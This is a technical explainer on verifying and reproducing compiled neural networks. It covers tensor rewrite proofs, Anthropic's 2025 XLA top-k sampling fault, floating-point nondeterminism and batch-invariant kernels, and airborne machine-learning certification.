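| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

TensorRight failed to verify six of the rules it could express. Three ran out of time and three needed facts about sums that TensorRight did not have, but none was disproved. Earlier automatic systems covered much less. TASO could express 14 of the rules and verify six of them, while PET could express 18 and verify 16. Both verified rules only for tensors of limited size. PET also relies on statistical testing and works only for linear expressions.

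The largest gap is the 29 rules that depend on layout, including rules for reshape, which keeps the same numbers in the same order but divides them into rows and columns differently. Its effect depends on the length of every axis at once, so the argument that removes axes one at a time does not work. Arora and colleagues expect to cover some simple reshape rules in future.

Proving rules that involve sums also requires human help. To show that two sums are equal, TensorRight tries to match each term in one with exactly one term in the other. The user suggests the matching and the solver checks it, so a wrong suggestion should fail. This worked for 13 of the 17 such rules that Arora and colleagues count as proved. For the other four, the user has to complete the argument, sometimes because one sum contains extra zeros that match nothing.

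The proofs cover booleans, integers and real numbers, but not floating point, so TensorRight could confirm that a rewrite is algebraically valid without bounding the error it introduces in floating point. For example, replacing the sum of a softmax's outputs with 1 is algebraically valid, but it changed the result of Reprise's test program.

A proved rule also depends on a trusted computing base. The researchers wrote the rules in TensorRight's own language, but XLA runs a separate C++ implementation. If the two differ, the proof describes a rule that XLA does not use. CompCert's developers avoid this problem by generating the working compiler from the same definitions their proofs cover. TensorRight's users must also trust its definitions of the operations, its code and the solvers.

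TensorRight is nonetheless practical for XLA's developers, who would not need to learn a proof assistant or replace their compiler. When a rule is wrong, the solver can return a counterexample that shows the developer which case to exclude. This should especially help with the narrow rules that developers have been reluctant to extend.

### Proof assistants and the rest of the compiler

Amanda Liu and others developed ATL, a tensor language modelled closely on Halide, a language for image processing. Arora and colleagues call ATL one of the first successful attempts to prove tensor rewrites correct for inputs of any shape. ATL's developers wrote the proofs in Coq, as CompCert's developers did.

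ATL covers rewrites that involve reshape, which TensorRight does not, but a person has to construct the proofs. ATL also has its own language, so its results do not automatically apply to a network that XLA compiles. An organization could accept the proof work for a small network that rarely changes, but it would be hard to justify for a team that adds new operations every month.

Proving rewrite rules correct would prevent only some of the bugs that testers have found. Liu and colleagues traced five of the 43 transformation bugs found by NNSmith to incorrect simplification of expressions, and in one of those, the ONNX Runtime crash, the rule itself was correct. Seven others came from changes of data layout and nine from confusion between 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Six of the eight TVM bugs that Reprise found were in GPU scheduling or code generation, which happen after the graph rewrites.

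Checking each build could cover more of these stages, as it does for seL4. It would also be partly easier, because a compiled network usually has known shapes and the checker need not consider every rank. But the check would need a definition of acceptable rounding error, and for TensorRT it would have to work from compiled kernels without their source code. Without such a check, developers have to test the compiled engine itself and repeat the tests whenever a rebuild may have selected different kernels.

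## The 2025 compiler fault in Anthropic's served models

Testers can miss a serious fault even in a compiled network that millions of people use. In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, changed the code that chooses each word of Claude's output. The change triggered a bug in XLA, which compiles this code for Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks). The software then sometimes discarded the most likely next word, although the models' weights had not changed.

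Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's account of faults in its own commercial service. It does not include the number of requests the compiler bug affected. The other two issues were a routing error, which sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

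### Two levels of precision

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A top-k operation finds the k most probable tokens, which helps the software exclude unlikely ones before it picks.

Anthropic keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Its models are too large for one chip, so the software has to sort probabilities that are spread across many chips.

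In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one. Anthropic deployed a workaround for this case.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's token probabilities were in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. But the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so XLA can make a program faster by converting some operations to 32 bits. The compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this and is on by default.

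A simplified example shows how two operations can then disagree:

| Precision | Token A | Token B | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.4008 | 0.4000 | A |
| bf16 | 0.4004 | 0.4004 | Tie |

Near 0.4, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to the same number. An operation in bf16 might break the tie in favour of B, while a 32-bit operation picks A. The extra precision makes the 32-bit operation more accurate but inconsistent with the bf16 one, so a later step that relies on both picking the same token can discard A.

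Anthropic later described this as "expected behavior" of the compiler setting. So XLA did not miscompile the program, and neither did GCC when it deleted the null-pointer check from the Linux driver. In both cases, the compiler did something it was permitted to do but that the programmers had not accounted for.

### The bug behind the workaround

In a change dated August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers identified the cause of the December problem and included a small program that reproduced it. They then rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. The postmortem dates the deployment to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives August 26 as the start of the resulting fault.

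The workaround had also been hiding a second problem, in an operation called approximate top-k. Exact sorting can be slow on a TPU, so the approximate version saves time by allowing some mistakes. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes the two stages of the algorithm, which first divides the values into buckets and then works on what remains. In the basic version, the first stage keeps the largest value from each bucket, and the second sorts these winners and returns the top k. Here is how it would look for the three most probable of eight tokens:

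| Bucket | Probabilities | Kept after the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.06 |

The exact answer is 0.45, 0.20 and 0.12. The approximate operation returns 0.45, 0.20 and 0.08, because 0.12 shared a bucket with a larger value. More buckets make such collisions rarer. If the software spreads tokens at random over ten buckets to find the top two, the second-largest shares a bucket with the largest about one time in ten, so the operation finds 95% of the correct tokens on average. The documentation of JAX, a Google library, gives the same figure as the default target.

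The largest value always survives, however many collisions there are, because no other value in its bucket is larger. The approximation should therefore drop only some of the less likely tokens. According to Anthropic, the bug made the operation drop the most probable token, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the results were sometimes "completely wrong". Anthropic calls this a miscompilation, and the term fits better here than for the December problem, since collisions between buckets could not explain losing the most probable token.

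Losing the top token can do a lot of damage. If a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.95 and the software discards it, the software has to choose from tokens that shared the other 5%. One wrong token can also lead to later errors, because the model's output becomes part of its input as it continues.

Anthropic had different amounts of evidence for the three models it thought the bug might have affected:

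| Model | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | Rolled back on September 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | User reports compatible with the bug | Rolled back on September 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Engineers could not reproduce the bug | Rolled back as a precaution |

On September 9, Anthropic reported in its status log that a bug had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. This appears to be the compiler bug, but in its postmortem eight days later, Anthropic said only that the compiler bug could have affected Sonnet 4.

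### Why engineers struggled to find it

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended partly on batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which users cannot see or control. Batch size can slightly change a network's output even without a bug, so a difference in output between two batches does not prove a fault.

The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step and whether debugging tools were on. This is plausible for a compiler bug, because a graph compiler optimizes neighbouring operations together. If an engineer adds an instruction to print an intermediate value, the compiler gets a different program, which may not trigger the bug.

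Anthropic sent XLA's engineers a small program that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The difference was a clue, but it also meant that testing on an ordinary processor could miss the fault. TensorFlow's *tf.math.approx_max_k*, the documentation for the same operation in another Google library, says the operation is optimized only for TPUs, so a test on an ordinary processor may never run the faulty code. The Air Force requires final regression tests on production-equivalent hardware, which guards against this kind of gap.

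An approximate operation is also harder to test than an exact one. A test that compares its output with the exact answer has to allow some missing tokens, and if it only counts them, it could accept a result that lacks the most important token, the one with the largest value. A better test would check separately that this token is always present.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released changes to a small group of users first. Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small declines are also hard to distinguish from random variation. If a model scores 80% on a 1,000-question benchmark and a bug then spoils one answer in a hundred, the expected score falls by 0.8 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the measured score by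 about 1.3 points.

User reports were a better signal but hard to interpret. They began in early August, before the compiler bug appeared, because the routing error had started on August 5. By the end of the month, three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to user conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

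### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, which was no longer much slower, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. This removed the faulty operation from Claude's sampling code but did not repair the compiler. At the time of the postmortem, Anthropic was still working with XLA's engineers on a fix.

The correction also changed the served models slightly. Anthropic warned that exact top-k could include different tokens near the probability threshold, and that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their own threshold. A correction like this can therefore invalidate earlier test results, even though it brings the models' behaviour closer to what the programmers intended.

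To improve detection, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating user feedback. None of these measures proves that a compiled program matches its source, but evaluations in production do test the deployed network under real conditions, including real batch sizes.

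A record of the weights would not have revealed the fault, because a checksum of the weight files should have been the same before and after the August deployment. The postmortem reports that the bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. A certificate for the weights would have applied equally to those customers and to the ones who were exposed to the bug.

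This problem is harder for outside users, who usually cannot inspect the weights or the servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how they might detect a change from a small number of requests. It formally defines a change as a difference in the model's parameters, but notes that compiler optimizations, the choice of GPU and routing errors can also alter the output. Under this definition, an alarm about the XLA bug would have been a false positive, though still useful to anyone who depended on Claude.

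Better monitoring of the compiled model does not catch faults in the rest of the product. In 2026, after new complaints about its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three product changes were the cause and that the serving layer was unaffected. One change was an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of evaluations later showed that this instruction had reduced quality by 3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic then promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that could affect the model's intelligence.

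### Similar faults in other serving software

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding tool Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, and OpenAI believed it had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations also showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed from service. The symptoms resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI did not attribute them to a compiler.

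Kernel faults are better documented in open-source serving software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 errors that degraded output without an error message in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Among the 70 resolved cases, 24.5% of the causes were in kernels and 19.4% came purely from limited numerical precision. Like other studies of reported bugs, this one probably under-represents subtle faults.

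When vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 model, accuracy on a common-sense benchmark was nearly 30% lower than with a reference program. The model also priced a $29 food order at $100. Gu and colleagues report that developers took three months to find the cause, a setting that limited every layer to recent text when only five layers in six should have been limited. The error was in vLLM's version of the model rather than in a compiler, but the weights were again correct.

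Gu and colleagues also diagnosed four new faults in a month, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, a faulty kernel from the FlashInfer library made Qwen 2's output inconsistent with the reference. Another affected a speech-recognition model and came from CUDA graph capture, which records a series of GPU operations so that the software can replay them faster. These two are closer to Anthropic's case because they arose in the software that makes a network run quickly. vLLM's developers warn that PyTorch's compiler component Inductor can in rare cases also generate a kernel that silently gives wrong results.

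To find such faults, Gu and colleagues built Ekka, which runs a model in the suspect program and in a trusted one, then compares the results component by component. It has to distinguish bugs from ordinary rounding, so it calculates a ratio for each component:

R = (distance of the suspect output from the high-precision reference) / (distance of the low-precision reference output from the high-precision reference).

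The calculation also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the suspect program's error is about as large as low precision alone would cause. In Gu and colleagues' tests, correct components stayed well below 1.5, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to 1,093. Ekka therefore does not need a fixed tolerance for rounding error.

On a set of 17 known faults, Ekka included the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts, at about $30 per case. It needs a correct reference program and an input that reproduces the fault, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for certifying a new build. It also works only with PyTorch. Ekka has to record intermediate results, and the recording might make a bug like Anthropic's disappear, because that bug could change when debugging tools were on.

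## Kernel fusion and the order of floating-point operations

A compiled network can give different outputs on two machines, or on the same machine at different times, even when its toolchain has no bugs. Floating-point formats keep a limited number of digits, so a chip may have to round after every addition. The total rounding error depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

Szász and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Single precision, the 32-bit format, has 24 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216) but only even numbers just above that. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again, and the final answer is 0. Double precision, the 64-bit format, has enough bits to give the correct answer of 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning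 that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

Longer sums can be added in more orders, so they have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which eight numbers that add up to exactly zero produced 102 different totals, all tiny, over 10,000 random orders.

### Why kernels change the order

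A GPU is fast because many processing units work at once, and a kernel has to divide each job among them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the consequence with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two units. If there is only one row, the kernel splits it so that both units have work. If there are four rows, each unit can take whole rows and add them from left to right. Suppose the row contains 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 in single precision:

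| Rows in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | (2^24 + 1) + (1 + 1) | 16,777,218 |
| Four | ((2^24 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 |
| Exact answer | | 16,777,219 |

Both orders are legitimate, and a proof over the real numbers, such as TensorRight's for XLA's rewrite rules, would treat them as equal.

Tiling has a similar effect. A matrix multiplication kernel divides the matrices into blocks, called tiles, that fit into the chip's fast memory. Each number in the output is a long sum of products, and the tile size can determine where one partial sum ends and the next begins.

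Kernel fusion can also remove a rounding step. Two separate kernels pass their intermediate result through memory, often as 16-bit numbers, while a fused kernel can keep it at 32 bits. The fused version is usually more accurate, but its output no longer matches that of the network the developers tested.

### Fused attention and the running softmax

Attention is the operation that lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The model calculates a score s for each earlier token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of vectors v that it has stored for those tokens. With m as the largest score, the result is

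output = Σ e^(s_j − m) v_j / Σ e^(s_j − m).

Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large, and has no effect on the result over the real numbers.

A simple implementation needs all the scores before it can find m, so it writes them to memory and reads them back. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by working through the tokens in blocks. They keep a running maximum m, a running denominator d and a running numerator u. When a block raises the maximum to m', the kernel rescales what it has so far and adds the new terms:

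d' = e^(m − m') d + Σ e^(s_j − m')

u' = e^(m − m') u + Σ e^(s_j − m') v_j

After the last block, u / d equals the original formula exactly if the arithmetic is exact. On a real chip, every rescaling introduces another rounding error, and the block boundaries determine when the rescaling happens. Here is the denominator for the scores 0, 1 and 1.3 on a machine that keeps three significant digits:

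| Step | All scores in one block | Scores 0 and 1 first, then 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First maximum | 1.3 | 1 |
| Sum of the first two terms | 0.273 + 0.741 = 1.01 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.37 |
| Rescale to the new maximum | Not needed | 1.37 × 0.741 = 1.02 |
| Add the last term | 1.01 + 1 = 2.01 | 1.02 + 1 = 2.02 |

The exact answer is about 2.013. Neither kernel contains a bug, but a compiler that switches between the two block sizes changes the network's output.

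Block boundaries can move even when the kernel stays the same. Serving software stores data for tokens it has already processed in the KV cache. Thinking Machines describes a kernel with blocks of 32 tokens that handles cached and new tokens separately. It splits 80 cached tokens into three blocks and 48 new ones into two. If the cache is empty, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks, so the additions happen in a different order.

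### When a verifier's bounds cover the deployed network

These effects matter for proofs about networks. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the mathematical network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. Simple sums show why interval analysis can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

Interval analysis rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up at each step. If the verifier uses the same number format and order of addition as the chip, its final bounds contain the chip's final result, whichever way the chip rounds. This is because the bounds contain the inputs at the start, and at each addition the chip's result lies between the sum of the lower bounds, rounded down, and the sum of the upper bounds, rounded up.

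This argument fails if the verifier and the chip add the terms in different orders. Suppose the verifier calculates (1 + 1) + ω in single precision, where ω = 2^24. Each step is exact, so both its bounds equal the true sum, ω + 2. A chip that calculates (ω + 1) + 1 gets ω, because each addition rounds back to ω, and this result lies outside the bounds.

If the chip may add the numbers in several orders, the verifier can take its lower bound from the order that gives the smallest result and its upper bound from the order that gives the largest. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find these orders. For ω and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest number first gives ω + 6, while adding it last gives ω + 4. For some other numbers, adding the largest first gives the smaller total. A closely related problem is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is also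 NP-hard in general, but they have not proved it.

More advanced verifiers track how values depend on the inputs, but for a sum of constants they reduce to interval analysis or something close to it. Some add a little slack for rounding errors, but not enough to cover every order of addition, even for a sum of ω and nine 1s.

Szász and colleagues tested eight real verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on their environment-sensitive networks. These networks were digit classifiers that responded to either the precision or the order of addition. Each verifier received the first 100 images of a standard test set, and it detected the hidden behaviour if it certified none of them as robust.

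| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy case | Order, harder case | Order, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |

In each case that MIPVerify missed, it certified 97 of the 100 images. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, since some verifiers use wider intervals or may happen to add the numbers in an order that reveals the problem.

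The precision results are the most worrying, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common and every verifier failed. The hardest case is weaker evidence of practical danger, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers missed a behavior that was possible but that nobody had observed. Szász and colleagues reply that a sound verifier should cover every order of operations a complex system might use, because engineers can rarely list them all.

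### One network on 75 platforms

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran trained image classifiers in TensorFlow on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory size. The same weights and input produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

On ordinary processors, the main cause of differing results was the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The number of cores also mattered. Nine types of Intel and AMD processor gave five different results with two cores each, but only three with 16 or more. With more cores, each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions, so processors that supported different widths added the numbers in the same order.

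Results varied more on GPUs. Each of the 11 GPU platforms gave scores that no other platform gave, and 39 of the 99 outputs tested on GPUs also varied between runs on the same GPU. TensorFlow timed several convolution algorithms before the first run and kept the fastest, much as TensorRT does when it builds an engine. TensorFlow timed each algorithm only once, so other activity on the computer could affect the choice. Over 33 runs, one GPU used six combinations of algorithms and produced four different results.

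In a comparison on ordinary processors, one classifier produced nine different results at 32 bits, four at 64 bits and three at 16 bits, so lower precision did not always mean more variation. Rounding to 16 bits erased many small differences, but it was hard to predict which processors would then agree.

Schlögl and colleagues did not enable XLA, so a graph compiler's rewrites could not have caused these differences. They also used only one version of TensorFlow, and updating it could add further variation.

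### Batch size as a hidden input

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines argues that a common explanation, that parallel processing units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Some GPU operations do add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but the kernels that normally run a language model do not. When a GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical.

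The post identifies batch size as the main cause. A server's kernels divide the work differently depending on the number of requests in the batch. The same set of requests gives the same outputs, but users cannot control who else is sending requests, so their own results appear random.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

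Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. For matrix multiplication, this meant using one tile configuration for every batch. Attention was harder because a long conversation may have to be split among several processing units. The usual method divides the conversation into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on how busy the GPU is. For example, 1,000 cached tokens might become four groups of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead, giving three groups of 256 and one of 232 regardless of the load.

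Deterministic generation was slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not optimized the code much, so these figures do not show the smallest possible slowdown.

### Later work on deterministic inference

vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Researchers have found that these modes can be slow. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a batch-invariant matrix multiplication at 63% below the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, whereas Thinking Machines had reported a loss of about 20%. Such comparisons depend heavily on the GPU and the shape of the matrices. In another test, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one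 of those requests needed a deterministic answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Gond and colleagues therefore let the server generate tokens with its ordinary fast kernels and check them afterwards. The checker processes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. It releases the tokens that match its calculation. If one does not match, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. The server can skip the check for requests that do not require determinism.

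CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels in another way. Most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. The padding wastes some computation, but each generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 for ordinary ones. CoRun does not guarantee the same output on different hardware or with different kernel versions.

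Zhao and colleagues prove that, on a fixed setup, a request's output does not depend on the other requests in the batch, its position in the batch or the order of arrival. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of determinism that also covers how a server divides prompts and reuses its cache. If two requests have the same prompt, the same starting state for random choices and the same configuration, the system must produce the same token and bit-identical scores at every output position that both requests reach. This must hold for any batch size, any division of the prompt and any use of the cache.

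Qin and colleagues tested existing software against this standard by varying all of these. Each figure below is the number of matching results out of 784 comparisons:

| Software and attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
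| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Tests of vLLM's batch-invariant mode found mismatches on Gemma but not on Llama, partly because of the running softmax. Depending on how vLLM divided a prompt, its Triton kernel could visit a block in which every token was hidden from the current one. That block should have had no effect, but it could reset the running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which changed later rounding. Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard such mismatches as bugs, because the developers had promised invariance only to batch size.

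Vosti is their own serving engine, and they proved that it meets the definition. One proof shows that scheduling and caching never change the data a request's calculation receives. That proof is about 65,000 lines long and covers 14,000 lines of engine and model code. A separate checker uses an SMT solver to show that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processed prompts more slowly. In a simulated work session, it took longer than SGLang's deterministic modes.

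The proof applies to the kernels' source code. Qin and colleagues trust the Triton compiler, which turns that code into GPU instructions, as seL4's developers trusted GCC before they checked the binary. Determinism is also weaker than correctness. As Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

### Do such small differences matter?

For image classifiers and ordinary inputs, the evidence mostly supports the view that these differences are tiny and can change a decision only when two options are almost tied. Schlögl and colleagues found that labels rarely changed. In an example from their conference slides, two Intel processors labelled an image "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. For a second input, with a confidence of almost exactly 0.5, the Intel processors gave the label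 "Shirt" and the AMD processor gave "Coat". *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) draws the same distinction for medical images: a numerical difference is harmless when the margin is large, but becomes visible when it changes the leading answer.

The objection is weaker for language models because they generate text one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. If rounding had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change. Gond and colleagues compared answers from a server under load with answers generated one request at a time. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most diverged almost immediately after it.

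Rounding differences can change an answer without making it worse. Both versions of the sentence about Feynman's birthplace are true, because he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in the early tokens of a reasoning model can lead to different chains of thought and affect its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst of several supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70% in task score. Rounding may not explain all of that gap, because outside researchers cannot see everything a provider changes between runs.

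Someone who looks for near-ties can also find them. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) showed how to amplify the small differences between the mathematical libraries that carry out a network's calculations. In its account of the work, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD says a specially made image might be classified as a cat with Intel's library and a dog with NVIDIA's. Even if such inputs are uncommon, a robustness proof cannot ignore them, because it is supposed to cover the worst input in a region, and the same is true of a weapon's "never" requirements.

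### The cost of the remedies

Fixing the order of operations would meet the condition under which interval bounds are practically sound. This may slow a small device very little. If the device always processes one input at a time with the same compiled kernels, it avoids variation from batch size and from choosing algorithms at run time. The Air Force already requires this kind of repeatability in nuclear weapon software by banning just-in-time compilation. Measurements of batch-invariant kernels show a larger slowdown on a busy server.

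Besides repeatable execution, a proof requires knowing the order of operations, including the order inside a GPU's matrix instructions. According to Thinking Machines, that order can differ from one instruction to another. The chip's manufacturer would have to document it, or engineers would have to choose a simpler processor. The proof would also apply to only one configuration, so a new kernel or a different chip would require another proof.

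In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't change the sum, barring overflow. Schlögl and colleagues note that converting a model to fixed-point arithmetic reportedly removed all the differences in an earlier experiment. But the conversion produces a quantized network, which needs its own tests or an error bound linking it to the original. Chips and drivers must also round the same way when they scale each sum back to a small integer. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's post about neural networks on Android, warns that replaying a self-driving car's decisions exactly would require keeping track of all its device driver versions.

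A third option is to leave the order free and calculate a bound that covers every possibility. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the error to

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−24 in single precision. This adds no work for the deployed network, but the bound grows quickly. For 50 numbers between −1 and 1, it is about 0.00015, which is small compared with most classification margins. For 4,096 such numbers, a realistic size for one sum in a language model, it is about 1. The actual error would usually be far smaller, but a verifier that has to allow for the worst case in every layer would leave most properties of a large network undecided.

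The formula also assumes that kernels only rearrange additions. Some of the convolution algorithms that Schlögl and colleagues observed first transform the inputs to use fewer multiplications. Those algorithms need separate error bounds, so engineers would have to either know which ones the compiler might choose or forbid the compiler to use them.

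## Civil aviation: carrying a network's meaning into certified code

The order in which numbers are added is one of many details that can change between training a network and installing it in an aircraft. Aviation regulators and manufacturers are drafting rules for that step, building on the existing standard for ordinary airborne software.

### Compilers under DO-178C

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

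Developers do not normally have to show that their compiler is correct. They derive tests from the requirements and run them on the compiled program, so the tests check the compiler's work as well as the developers'. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. A tool needs qualification only when it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. For example, a code generator whose output nobody verifies could put an error into level A software, so it would need qualification at the strictest of DO-330's five levels.

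At level A, developers must also find any object code that can't be traced to the source code and verify it separately. Developers must measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the program's decisions, and they usually do this on the source code. But a compiler can add instructions that have no counterpart there, such as a check that an array index is in range, and a branch in those instructions could go untested without lowering the measured coverage. A common method for finding such instructions is to compile samples of every language construct the project uses, with the project's compiler settings, and inspect the assembly code. CompCert's proof of semantic preservation doesn't establish traceability, since correct object code can still be hard to trace.

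These methods work less well for a network. Under DO-178C, code should implement written requirements, but machine learning infers a function from data (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). No requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.504. Code coverage is also much less informative, because a network's code consists mostly of loops that run the same way for every input. One test can execute nearly every line and reveal very little about the network's behaviour.

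Most of the evidence about a network comes from tests that developers run on the trained model in a training framework such as Keras or PyTorch. Certification normally requires verification in the target environment, unless the developer can justify using results from elsewhere. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could justify this.

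### The draft standard and EASA's proposals

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has been working on a standard for airborne machine learning since 2019. It has published two preparatory documents through SAE International. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analyses the gaps in existing standards, and the second document, from 2024, is a taxonomy without objectives or guidance.

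The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In slides from the same month, the joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), gave June 2026 as its publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has listed December 31, 2026. According to *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026), the standard was still unpublished in March 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met the June target.

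In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation was due to last three months (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

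Both EASA's earlier guidance and the draft standard use a W-shaped process. In the first V, developers design, train and verify the model. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result. Valot and colleagues report that both documents cover only supervised models that finish training before installation, and only functions whose failure would be "major" or "minor" (levels C and D of DO-178C). The draft therefore offers no route to certification for a network whose failure could be catastrophic, and the level A rule on tracing object code would not apply to the networks it covers.

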